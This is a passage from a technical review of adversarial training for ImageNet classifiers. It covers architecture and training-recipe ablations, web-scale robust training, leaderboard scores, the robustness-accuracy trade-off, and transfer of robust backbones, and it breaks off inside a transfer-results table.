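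Singh and colleagues tried several designs to find out which property of the stem matters. Overlap alone is not enough, since a single layer with 7 × 7 windows placed every four pixels left ℓ2 robustness at 38.4%, even though it covers the same area per output as the two small layers. Two layers with a 7 × 7 window in the first gave 38.8%. Shrinking that first window to 5 × 5 gave 44.2%, and shrinking it to 3 × 3 gave 47.8%. The small first window therefore seems important, although the difference between 5 × 5 and 3 × 3 became negligible when the whole network had gone through standard training first. Singh and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

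The benefit also shrinks in larger networks. For ConvNeXt-B, the convolutional stem raised ℓ2 robustness by only 1.6 points and ℓ1 robustness by one. With the same change, ViT-B gained 2.6 points against ℓ∞ attacks and 2.2 against ℓ2 attacks, but lost 1.9 against ℓ1 attacks. Singh and colleagues also tried the reverse on InternImage, replacing its convolutional stem with a patch stem. This left ℓ∞ robustness at 47.0% and lowered ℓ2 and ℓ1 robustness by less than 1.5 points.

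Stock implementations of ConvNeXt and ViT have a patch stem, so anyone reusing a checkpoint with a convolutional stem has to change the code for the first layers before loading it.

### Starting from a standard model

The 2020 recipe starts from random weights. Singh and colleagues instead start from a fully trained standard classifier, usually downloaded from timm, a public library of image models. Such a network has almost no robustness, but its loss on clean images is already low. This helps early in adversarial training, when a randomly initialised network has to learn the categories and resist attacks at the same time, and runs sometimes fail altogether.

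Starting adversarial training from standard weights raised the ℓ∞ robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-T by 4.5 points and that of ViT-S by 7.3, and raised the clean accuracy of both by more than five points. Nobody had published standard weights for the networks with a convolutional stem, so before adversarial training, Singh and colleagues initialized the stem randomly, copied the other layers from the patch-stem version, and trained the networks on ordinary images for 50 to 100 epochs.

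Starting adversarial training from a better standard model made little difference to robust accuracy. Singh and colleagues also tried starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of about 13 million images, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. Robust accuracy changed by between −0.4 and +0.2 points. They report that Mo and colleagues had seen the same result when training robust CIFAR-10 models from the two kinds of weights.

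The ablation does not show how much of the gain comes from extra training, because no run from a random start gets additional adversarial epochs to match the computation used to train the standard model. Two larger networks allow an indirect comparison. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the ARES ConvNeXt-B as trained without pretrained weights. It reached 55.8% after 300 epochs with three attack steps. The ConvNeXt-B of Singh and colleagues, which started from standard-trained weights and used the convolutional stem, reached 56.3% after 250 epochs. With schedules this long, starting from standard-trained weights may do more to shorten training than to improve the final result, which would fit Liu and colleagues' observation that pretrained weights speed up adversarial training.

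The same idea works for moving to a larger budget. Singh and colleagues took networks already robust at 4/255 and trained them at 8/255 for 25 epochs. Their ConvNeXt-B reached 33.2% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 28.7% for XCiT-L, a large transformer that another group had trained at that budget from scratch. Much of that robustness came from the earlier training, since a ConvNeXt-B trained for 250 epochs at 4/255 alone already reaches 30.4% at 8/255.

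### The dispute over augmentation

Data augmentation alters the training images at random, so that the network rarely sees exactly the same picture twice. The basic form crops each image at a random position. Heavy augmentation usually combines four methods:

- RandAugment applies a few randomly chosen distortions, such as rotations or colour shifts.
- MixUp blends two images and their labels.
- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the area.
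- Random Erasing overwrites a rectangle.

Standard training of vision transformers depends on heavy augmentation, but *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) found that it harms adversarial training. The paper tested all sixteen combinations of four augmentation methods on a subset of 100 ImageNet categories, using XCiT, a transformer whose attention compares feature channels instead of patches. Robust accuracy was highest with none of the four methods or with Random Erasing alone. Either choice beat using all four by 3.84 points, and the most robust models also had the best clean accuracy.

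Their explanation is that adversarial training already regularises the network. The attacks make every image harder to fit, and adding strong augmentation makes the optimisation too difficult. They also found that few-step attacks stayed more effective throughout training under their light recipe, so the network kept learning from images closer to the worst case.

On the full ImageNet-1K, the usual recipe for transformers gave a small XCiT a robust accuracy of 28.7%, well below the 35.5% of a ResNet-50 with GELU. The light recipe raised it to 41.8%. Debenedetti and colleagues also increased the attack budget gradually at the start of training and used a larger weight decay than the usual 0.05, so the 13-point gain includes the effect of those changes too.

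By contrast, Singh and colleagues found in their ablation that heavy augmentation added 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-T and 5.3 points for the same model with a convolutional stem. They argue that earlier work had trouble with heavy augmentation because it started from random weights, and that starting from a model with standard training makes heavy augmentation usable from the first epoch.

Initialisation does explain why training no longer fails. It doesn't show that transformers benefit. In the same ablation, heavy augmentation changed the robust accuracy of ViT-S by +0.1 points, and by −0.3 with the convolutional stem. Singh and colleagues also compared three levels of augmentation directly, on networks with the convolutional stem:

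| Augmentation, 50 epochs | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|
| Basic (random crop) | 44.3% | 42.2% |
| Light recipe of Debenedetti and colleagues | 43.6% | 45.3% |
| Heavy | 44.0% | 47.5% |

ConvNeXt improved with more augmentation, but the ViT's three results differ by no more than noise. Singh and colleagues think that isotropic networks need longer training to benefit, and their ViTs improve a lot between 50 and 300 epochs. However, they report no 300-epoch run with basic augmentation, so the improvement could come from the extra epochs alone.

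Heavy augmentation can also work without a standard start. Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2023) used it on a ViT-B with 300 epochs of training and a gentler rise in the learning rate, and reached 53.5%. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) avoided a collapse by strengthening the augmentation step by step. Both remedies make early training easier, which is also the purpose of the gradual budget used by Debenedetti and colleagues.

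Findings on weight decay also conflict. Debenedetti and colleagues recommend raising it, but when Singh and colleagues raised it from 0.05 to 0.5, ConvNeXt-T fell from 47.5% to 27.5% and ViT-S from 44.0% to 37.2%. A setting found with one starting point and network can evidently do harm with another.

### Longer training and stronger attacks

Training for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised the robust accuracy of ConvNeXt-T by 2.1 points and that of ViT-S by 4.8, but took six times as much computation. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, Mo and colleagues had concluded that longer training does not help, based on experiments on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Singh and colleagues take the different results as a sign that conclusions from these smaller data sets do not carry over to the full ImageNet.

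More attack steps bring less. For ConvNeXt-T with the convolutional stem, two steps instead of one raised robust accuracy from 46.4% to 47.5% after 50 epochs. Three steps instead of two raised it from 49.5% to 50.2% after 300, and for ConvNeXt-B the third step was worth 0.14 points. The cost of a run is easiest to compare by counting gradient computations per training image, as for the earlier methods:

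| Network | Epochs | Attack steps | Gradient computations per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, light recipe | 110 | 1 | 220 | 44.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 50 | 1 | 100 | 46.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 50 | 2 | 150 | 47.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 300 | 2 | 900 | 49.5% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 300 | 3 | 1,200 | 50.2% |

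The last row uses eight times as much adversarial training as the third and scores 2.7 points higher. These counts leave out the standard training that came first, so they understate the total training for every row except the top one.

Long adversarial training can cause overfitting, where robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on new ones. Liu and colleagues call this a severe problem. For ARES, they ran ablations of data augmentation, regularisation, weight averaging and pretraining, and report that most of these techniques work by preventing overfitting. Debenedetti and colleagues keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack. Singh and colleagues choose the most robust checkpoint using 4,000 separate images, so that the choice does not bias the test score.

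Some of the tricks make little difference once the larger changes are in place. Singh and colleagues found that averaging the weights over recent updates had almost no effect. In their tests, label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% for the correct category with a slightly lower one, changed robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Their choice of APGD over ordinary PGD for the training attack had a larger effect, raising robust accuracy by 1.1 points and lowering clean accuracy by 1.8 points.

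### Larger test images

Singh and colleagues improved their networks without further training by enlarging the test images beyond the 224 × 224 pixels used in training. Standard models often gain clean accuracy this way. One might expect robust accuracy to fall, because an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget can alter every value independently and a 256 × 256 image has 31% more values.

The gain in accuracy outweighed the gain in attack strength. ConvNeXt-T with the convolutional stem rose from 49.5% to 50.8% at 288 × 288, and ConvNeXt-B rose from 56.1% to 57.3% at 256 × 256. Every tested network peaked at one of these two sizes. The benefit shrinks at larger perturbation budgets. At 8/255, ConvNeXt-B gained 0.6 points at 256 × 256 but lost 2.5 at 320 × 320.

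ℓ2 results are harder to compare across image sizes. If ε stays at 2 while the image grows, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can change each pixel value less, which weakens the threat model. Going from 224 to 320 pixels reduces the change per value by 30%. Wang and colleagues list a ConvNeXt-L whose ℓ2 robust accuracy rises from 47.0% to 56.2% between these two sizes with ε fixed. Much of that increase probably comes from the weaker attack, because Singh and colleagues found only marginal ℓ2 gains when they scaled ε with the image size.

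### Web-scale data

All the models described so far learned robustness from the 1.28 million images of ImageNet-1K. Wang and colleagues built AdvXL, a training method that makes it practical to use a thousand times as many. It splits adversarial training into a long stage that uses little compute per image and a short stage that uses more.

In the basic version, the first stage uses images of 112 × 112 pixels and a single attack step. A ViT splits such an image into a quarter as many patches as a full-sized one, which cuts computation by about three quarters. The second stage uses 224 × 224 pixels and three attack steps. In trials with a ViT-B on ImageNet-1K, using small images in the first stage lowered accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Hiding three quarters of the patches instead saved the same computation but lowered accuracy to between 46.5% and 49.3%. Three attack steps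 in the first stage gave no better result than one. Without the second stage, accuracy was only 39.3%.

Web images come with captions instead of category labels, so AdvXL uses a different loss for them. It encodes each caption with the text encoder of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same feature space, and keeps that encoder fixed. The image network learns to produce features close to those of the image's own caption and far from those of the other captions in the batch. The attack alters the image to increase this loss, and training updates the network to reduce it, which is the same min-max structure used with category labels.

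Wang and colleagues then increased the size of the network, the data and the length of training. Their results under 20-step PGD, which is a weaker test than AutoAttack, were as follows:

| Network | Data besides ImageNet-1K | Training samples in the first stage | Relative compute | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 256 million | 1 | 52.5% |
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 3.4 | 54.7% |
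| ViT-H | None | 256 million | 11 | 54.9% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 3.4 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 6.8 | 58.3% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 16 | 60.5% |
| ViT-L | LAION-400M (400 million web images) | 2.56 billion | 18 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B (1.3 billion web images) | 5.12 billion | 77 | 68.2% |

In the only comparison that isolates the effect of the data, adding ImageNet-21K to the training of ViT-L, with the same number of samples, raised accuracy by 1.4 points. Tripling the number of samples added another 2.2 points. Web images brought much larger gains, but those runs combined more varied data with far longer training, and Wang and colleagues did not separate the two effects at that scale. Their results show that the benefits of model size and data depend on each other. ViT-H was hardly better than ViT-L when trained on ImageNet-1K,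 but it was 2.2 points better with ImageNet-21K.

The ranking of architectures also changed. A ConvNeXt-B beat the ViT-B by 1.7 points with ImageNet-1K alone, but a ViT-L beat the ConvNeXt-L by 3.7 points with LAION-400M. So results from small networks are a poor guide to which architecture will be most robust after training on web data.

The largest model is a ViT-g with about one billion parameters. It processed 5.12 billion samples at 84 × 84 pixels, then 38.4 million at 224 × 224 and 6.4 million at 336 × 336. Training took about 6 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 12 times as many as the ARES Swin-L. Wang and colleagues estimate that the same number of samples at full resolution and attack strength would have taken 20 times more computation. Under AutoAttack on RobustBench's 5,000 images, the ViT-g reached 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, 70.4% against ℓ2 attacks and 46.7% against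 ℓ1 attacks, although it had trained only against ℓ∞ attacks.

More data helps much less without adversarial training. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images, such as DINOv2, did better than others trained on far more. But the attacks were random noise, masks, inserted objects, common corruptions and style changes. None of them uses the network's gradients, so the results are weak evidence about accuracy under AutoAttack.

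### The best published score

The AdvXL models have the highest ImageNet scores among those with public weights, by a wide margin:

| Model | Year | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Training images beyond ImageNet-1K | Source of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvXL ViT-g/14 | 2024 | 71.0% | DataComp-1B | Project's GitHub page |
| AdvXL ViT-H/14 | 2024 | 69.8% | DataComp-1B | Project's GitHub page |
| MIMIR Swin-L | 2023 | 59.68% | Not stated in the zoo | RobustBench |
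| ARES Swin-L | 2023 | 59.56% | None | RobustBench |
| ARES ConvNeXt-L | 2023 | 58.48% | None | RobustBench |
| ConvNeXt-L, convolutional stem | 2023 | 57.70% | None | RobustBench |

AdvXL's developers reported both of its scores themselves. Their code release, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), links to both sets of weights and includes scripts for repeating the AutoAttack tests. As of May 2026, neither model was in RobustBench's zoo. The top entry there was a Swin-L trained with MIMIR, a method based on reconstructing hidden parts of images. Its lead over the ARES Swin-L amounts to six of the 5,000 test images.

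The zoo has no ImageNet ℓ∞ entries from after 2024, which makes it a weak guide to the state of the art in late 2026. A newer model may have passed 71.0%, so that figure is best read as a minimum for what adversarial training can achieve on ImageNet.

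## How much clean accuracy does robustness cost?

At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, adversarial training typically lowers an ImageNet classifier's clean accuracy by 6 to 12 points compared with standard training of the same architecture. The drop is close to zero at very small budgets and can exceed 20 points at 8/255.

### One recipe at many budgets

Because Salman and colleagues used one recipe throughout, their collection isolates the effect of ε. Their ℓ2 models have these clean accuracies on ImageNet:

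| ℓ2 budget | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50 ×2 | WideResNet-50 ×4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 69.79% | 75.80% | 76.97% | 77.91% |
| 0.05 | 69.15% | 75.59% | 77.17% | 77.77% |
| 0.25 | 67.43% | 74.14% | 76.21% | 77.10% |
| 1 | 62.32% | 70.43% | 73.41% | 75.51% |
| 3 | 53.12% | 62.83% | 66.90% | 69.67% |
| 5 | 45.59% | 56.13% | 60.94% | 65.20% |
| Points lost at ε = 3 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 10.1 | 8.2 |

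Up to ε = 0.05, no network loses more than 0.7 points of clean accuracy, and the ×2 network gains slightly. Only one network was trained per setting, so such small differences could be chance. Beyond ε = 1, the ResNet-50 loses three to four points for each further unit of ε.

Wider networks lose less clean accuracy. Among the three 50-layer networks, the loss at ε = 3 falls from 13.0 to 8.2 points as the width quadruples. ResNet-18 is less useful for this comparison because it is shallower as well as narrower. When Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on two of the collection's ℓ∞ models, the ×2 network reached 41.7% robust accuracy and the ResNet-50 reached 36.9%, so the extra clean accuracy does not come from weaker robustness.

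The ℓ∞ models show the same pattern. ResNet-50's clean accuracy falls from 73.73% at a budget of 0.5/255 to 69.10% at 2/255, 63.86% at 4/255 and 54.53% at 8/255. At 4/255, ResNet-18 loses 17.3 points of clean accuracy and the ×2 network loses 8.6.

Salman and colleagues also trained six other architectures at an ℓ2 budget of 3. Clean accuracy fell most for two small networks designed for phones, ShuffleNet (21.4 points) and MNASNet (19.9), and least for DenseNet-161 (11.3) and ResNeXt-50 (11.4). The number of parameters does not fully explain these differences, since VGG-16 has about five times as many as ResNet-50 but loses 16.9 points.

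Training for a larger perturbation budget than one needs can reduce both clean and robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues compared two robust ResNet-152 models, one trained at 4/255 and an older one from another group trained at 16/255. The older model had lower clean accuracy (65.4% against 72.4%) and lower robust accuracy at 4/255 (41.0% against 46.7%). Its robust accuracy was higher only at larger budgets, such as 8/255. The two training recipes differ in other ways too, so the budget may not account for the whole difference.

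### Robust models and their standard counterparts

To measure the cost across many groups' models, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 RobustBench entries with standard models. Thirty of them are ImageNet models tested at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. On average, these are 8.52 points less accurate on clean images than a standard model of the same architecture. The differences range from 20.51 points below the standard model to 0.39 points above it. (These figures come from the paper's tables, which some of its captions contradict. One caption puts the ImageNet reference at 93.58%, although no standard model in the tables exceeds 91.00%.)

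Bunzel also gives a much larger gap of 17.88 points, measured against the best standard model, CoCa. CoCa is a far larger network trained on billions of additional images, whereas 29 of the 30 robust models used no additional data. Standard models with the same architectures as the robust ones average 81.64%, so 9.36 of the 17.88 points are the difference between CoCa and those standard models and have nothing to do with adversarial training. Bunzel's comparison with "no extra data" models does not solve this problem, because it relies on a flag in the Papers with Code leaderboards and its best score is still 91.00%.

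Even the comparison by architecture depends on which standard weights are used. For many older networks, torchvision offers one set from the original training recipe and one from an improved recipe. Bunzel uses the original set, which makes the accuracy loss look smaller for ResNets. The robust ×2 WideResNet-50 of Salman and colleagues is 8.6 points below their own standard version, which reaches 76.97%, but 12.7 points below the standard Wide-ResNet-50 that Liu and colleagues list at 81.5%.

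The original weights are the fairer baseline for a robust network trained with the 2020 recipe, since neither model benefits from later improvements. Comparing them with a robust ResNet trained with a modern recipe understates the cost of robustness. This is mostly not a problem for ConvNeXt and Swin, because their first published weights already came from modern recipes. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 6.2 points for ConvNeXt-L, 6.7 for ConvNeXt-B and 6.6 for Swin-B.

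The ten most robust ImageNet models in VanillaBench have a mean clean accuracy of 77.94%. The most robust is a Swin-L modified with MeanSparse after training, which has 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy. This leaderboard entry beats the MIMIR Swin-L, the top model in the RobustBench zoo, by more than two points of robust accuracy. Mean clean accuracy among each year's new entries rose from 60.25% in 2020 to 77.35% in 2024, as better networks and recipes improved both clean and robust accuracy.

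### Toy problems where the trade-off is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that some loss of clean accuracy may be inevitable, no matter how much training data there is. They prove this for an artificial task with two equally likely classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y with a probability of, say, 95% and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

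With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, one weak feature predicts the right class only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can shift every weak feature towards the wrong class, which changes the mean of the average to −0.03y and reduces accuracy to 0.13%. The same budget is far too small to flip the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

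Tsipras and colleagues construct a data distribution on which they prove that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

The factor of 19 comes from inputs whose strong feature points to +1 while the weak features point to −1. Without an attack, such inputs mostly belong to class −1 and make up 5% of that class. Under attack, 95% of class +1 inputs look like this. The classifier has to answer −1 to be right without an attack and +1 to be right under attack. Each point of clean accuracy it gives up on these inputs therefore gains at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy.

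Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, describe the trade-off by splitting the error under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unmodified images that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share of images that the model gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to move them across it. For the standard ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues, attacked at 4/255, natural error is 23.9% and boundary error is 76.1%. For a robust ResNet-50 from the same library, they are 37.6% and about 29%. Adversarial training thus raised natural error by about 14 points and lowered boundary error by about 47 points.

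Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each part. For two classes, with f(x) as a score whose sign gives the prediction, it solves

minimise over f: average of [ φ(f(x)·y) + maximum over x′ within ε of x of φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ) ]

where φ is a loss that gets smaller as its argument grows. The second term does not contain the label y. It penalises the model for changing its answer between x and x′, whether or not the answer was right. A large λ favours clean accuracy, and a small one favours robustness.

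Zhang and colleagues also give their own toy problem, in which stripes of width ε on the line from 0 to 1 alternate between two classes. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a stripe of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer.

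### Do photographs behave like the toy problems?

In both toy problems, the attacker can change an input so that it really belongs to the other class. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that the changes in Tsipras and colleagues' example do not produce proper adversarial examples. Its version has one weak feature, with η = 3, and a strong feature that is right 90% of the time. If the attacker takes an input of class +1 whose strong feature is −1 and moves the weak feature from 3 to −3, an input with those values is about 600 million times more likely in the data to come from class −1, so −1 is the sensible answer.

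Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart images of different classes are in several data sets. In Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with a few broad classes, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two training images of different classes was 0.180 on the 0–1 scale, excluding a few duplicate and very noisy images. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 can close at most 0.031 of that gap, even by changing both images.

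They then prove that such separation allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose different classes are at least 2r apart, and a classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. If an image changes by less than r, it stays less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

This proves that a suitable classifier exists, but not that anyone can train it. Measuring the distance to a class requires knowing every image that could belong to it. The separation is also weak evidence of how hard the task is. Two unrelated photographs almost always differ by more than 0.180 in at least one of their 150,528 values, so a data set with random labels would probably pass the same test.

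Yang and colleagues' training results are more informative. On Restricted ImageNet, with a budget of 0.005 (about 1.3/255), adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 93.47% to 90.33% on test images and from 97.72% to 96.22% on training images. About half of the 3.1-point drop in test accuracy therefore came from poorer generalisation, meaning a larger gap between training and test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, poorer generalisation accounted for nearly all of a 10.3-point drop, because the adversarially trained network still classified 99.84% of the clean training images correctly.

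If poor generalisation causes much of the loss in clean accuracy, techniques that improve generalisation should reduce that loss. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, a data set of house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 91.68% to 93.05% and robust accuracy from 54.17% to 57.90%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose by 1.7 points, but robust accuracy fell by 0.4 points. They did not test dropout on Restricted ImageNet.

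Clean accuracy also depends on the balance between the two TRADES terms. When Yang and colleagues doubled the weight of the robustness term from 3 to 6 on Restricted ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 90.75% to 88.92%, while robust accuracy stayed at about 82%. Robust models may therefore lose some clean accuracy without gaining robustness.

More data is another possible remedy. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues study a regression problem in which a function that is both accurate and robust exists, but adversarial training on a few points finds a worse one. The gap in standard error between adversarial and standard training shrinks as the training set grows. The additional points don't need human labels, because a standard model can label them before robust training starts, a method called robust self-training.

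*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves that robust self-training removes the trade-off in linear regression. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training with unlabelled images from the Tiny Images collection improved both clean and robust accuracy over ordinary adversarial training at every training-set size tested. These gains over adversarial training do not establish that the method matches a standard model's clean accuracy.

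Tsipras and colleagues found a different effect of data size. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on MNIST, but began to reduce accuracy as the number of images grew. Both findings can hold if the loss in clean accuracy first appears as data grows and then shrinks with far more data, but these experiments do not test that on ImageNet.

The theorems show that a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy can be unavoidable for some data, but not that this is true of photographs at a budget of 4/255. The evidence on width, generalisation and unlabelled images suggests that much of the present loss of clean accuracy comes from limits of networks, data and training methods. It is unknown how much of that loss better training could remove on ImageNet. Only one of the 30 models in VanillaBench has higher clean accuracy than its standard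 counterpart.

### Natural changes in the images

A user might accept lower clean accuracy if the robust model coped better with unfamiliar photographs. Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet's validation set and nine other test sets, and for most architectures adversarial training reduced accuracy on most of them. In this selection of their results, each cell gives the standard model's score first and the adversarially trained model's second:

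| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-L | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Nothing | 75.9 → 66.1 | 84.3 → 78.1 | 75.8 → 73.4 |
| ObjectNet | Backgrounds, rotations, viewpoints | 17.9 → 9.1 | 27.1 → 17.7 | 13.2 → 12.7 |
| ImageNet-V | Viewpoints chosen to cause errors | 12.5 → 7.5 | 22.0 → 12.8 | 13.3 → 9.4 |
| ImageNet-A | Difficult natural photographs | 0.1 → 2.6 | 41.3 → 14.1 | 11.4 → 8.9 |
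| ImageNet-C | Noise, blur, weather | 23.3 → 15.3 | 55.4 → 40.7 | 34.3 → 36.6 |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons | 35.4 → 40.3 | 53.5 → 59.4 | 32.8 → 50.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Style transfer | 7.4 → 13.2 | 23.9 → 25.2 | 10.9 → 22.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 23.0 → 21.8 | 40.1 → 45.1 | 23.7 → 35.7 |

All scores are accuracies in percent except those for ImageNet-C, which are 100% minus an error rate measured relative to AlexNet's. The ResNet-50's gain on ImageNet-A means little, because that dataset consists of images chosen because a standard ResNet-50 gets them wrong.

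Adversarial training lowers ConvNeXt-L's accuracy by 6.2 points on ordinary ImageNet images, but by 14.7 points on ImageNet-C and 27.2 on ImageNet-A. An adversarially robust model may therefore handle blur or odd camera angles worse than a standard one.

The exceptions are mostly changes of style. Liu and colleagues see the gains on art and stylised images as evidence that robust models rely more on shape and less on texture. But this reliance on shape did not help with new viewpoints or unusual objects.

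Among the architectures, only ViT has a higher average score after adversarial training. Liu and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples act as data augmentation for a network with few built-in assumptions about images. A weak baseline may also contribute to the gain, since their standard ViT-B is no more accurate on ImageNet than their ResNet-50. A non-robust ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K beats the robust one on every test set in the table.

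### Mixing a robust and a standard model

Instead of looking for one network that does well on both counts, one can run a standard and a robust model on the same image and average their probabilities:

mixed probability = (1 − α) · standard model's probability + α · robust model's probability

If α is 0.6 and an attack makes the standard model completely certain of a wrong category, the mixture is still correct when the robust model's probability for the right category exceeds its probability for the wrong one by more than 0.4/0.6, or about 67 percentage points. On a clean image, the standard model can correct the robust model's mistake if the robust model is not too confident in it. A mixture therefore works best when the robust model is very confident in its correct answers and much less confident in its errors.

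*MixedNUTS* (2024), by Bai, Zhou and colleagues, increases this difference in confidence by passing the model's scores through a nonlinear function. A search over candidate values picks the function's three settings, and neither network is trained further. The function hardly changes the model's own accuracy, so the improvement comes from the changed confidence.

On ImageNet, the mixture reaches 81.48% clean accuracy, about 2.8 points more than the ARES Swin-L, and 58.50% robust accuracy, about 1.1 points less. Its clean accuracy is the highest among the ImageNet models in VanillaBench, although in the text Bunzel attributes the highest clean accuracy to a ConvNeXt-B by Singh and colleagues.

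The ImageNet mixture has 394.5 million parameters, about twice as many as a Swin-L, and both of its networks have to process every image. It combines the networks' probabilities for ImageNet's categories, so it does not produce a single set of features to reuse. Someone who wanted the same benefit on a new task would have to adapt both networks and then choose the mixing settings again.

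## Do robust backbones give better accuracy on new classification tasks?

Robust backbones clearly improve accuracy on low-resolution images such as CIFAR-10's, especially when labelled images are scarce or the backbone stays frozen. On most other classification tasks, a fully retrained robust backbone does about as well as a standard one, and a backbone trained with a large perturbation budget usually does worse. Nearly all the evidence comes from convolutional networks tested in 2020.

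### Why one would expect robust backbones to do worse

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained 16 convolutional networks with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8% and transferred them to 12 other classification datasets. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on those datasets was 0.99 with fixed features and 0.96 with full-network transfer. They measured accuracy in log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because a one-point gain means much more at 99% than at 50%.

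By this rule, robust backbones should transfer badly because their ImageNet accuracy is low. The ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 has an ImageNet accuracy of 62.8%, well below the worst of the 16 networks.

However, the rule held for fixed features only because all 16 networks had the same training settings. When Kornblith and colleagues used publicly available checkpoints instead, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to settings such as label smoothing and dropout, which changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point. With fixed features, switching from the usual Inception settings to the best ones improved transfer accuracy about as much as switching from the worst ImageNet network to the best. Full-network transfer was much less sensitive to these settings. So before anyone tested robust backbones, there was evidence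 that the training method could matter as much as ImageNet accuracy, at least for fixed features.

### The 12-dataset comparison

Salman and colleagues used 11 of the same datasets and added Caltech-256, with training sets ranging from 2,040 images (Flowers) to 75,750 (Food). They transferred four networks from their collection (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, and the ×2 and ×4 WideResNet-50s), each in a standard version and a robust version for each of the nine ℓ2 budgets.

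For each dataset, they picked the best of four standard models and the best of 36 robust ones. They then trained each of the two ten more times with new random seeds and compared the average accuracies with Welch's t-test, which checks whether a difference is large compared with the variation between runs. Each cell below gives the standard model's accuracy first and the robust model's second. The last column shows which budget did best with fixed features in their full grid of results.

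| Dataset | Fixed features (%) | Lead | Full network (%) | Lead | Best ε, fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (models) | 38.52 → 44.24 | +5.72 | 86.19 → 86.26 | +0.07 | 0.05 |
| Birdsnap (bird species) | 48.40 → 50.75 | +2.35 | 75.90 → 76.41 | +0.51 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects, 32 × 32) | 81.29 → 95.50 | +14.21 | 97.72 → 98.70 | +0.98 | 3 |
| CIFAR-100 (objects, 32 × 32) | 60.08 → 81.16 | +21.08 | 86.20 → 89.22 | +3.02 | 3 |
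| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01 → 92.54 | +2.53 | 94.85 → 95.67 | +0.82 | 0.25 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87 → 85.16 | +2.29 | 86.54 → 87.92 | +1.38 | 0.03 |
| Cars (models) | 44.54 → 51.35 | +6.81 | 91.37 → 91.37 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32 → 70.38 | +0.06 | 76.11 → 77.05 | +0.94 | 0.03 |
| Flowers (species) | 91.83 → 92.05 | +0.22 | 97.13 → 96.94 | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| Food (dishes) | 65.73 → 69.32 | +3.59 | 88.61 → 89.10 | +0.49 | 0.01 |
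| Pets (breeds) | 91.92 → 92.08 | +0.16 | 94.43 → 94.36 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
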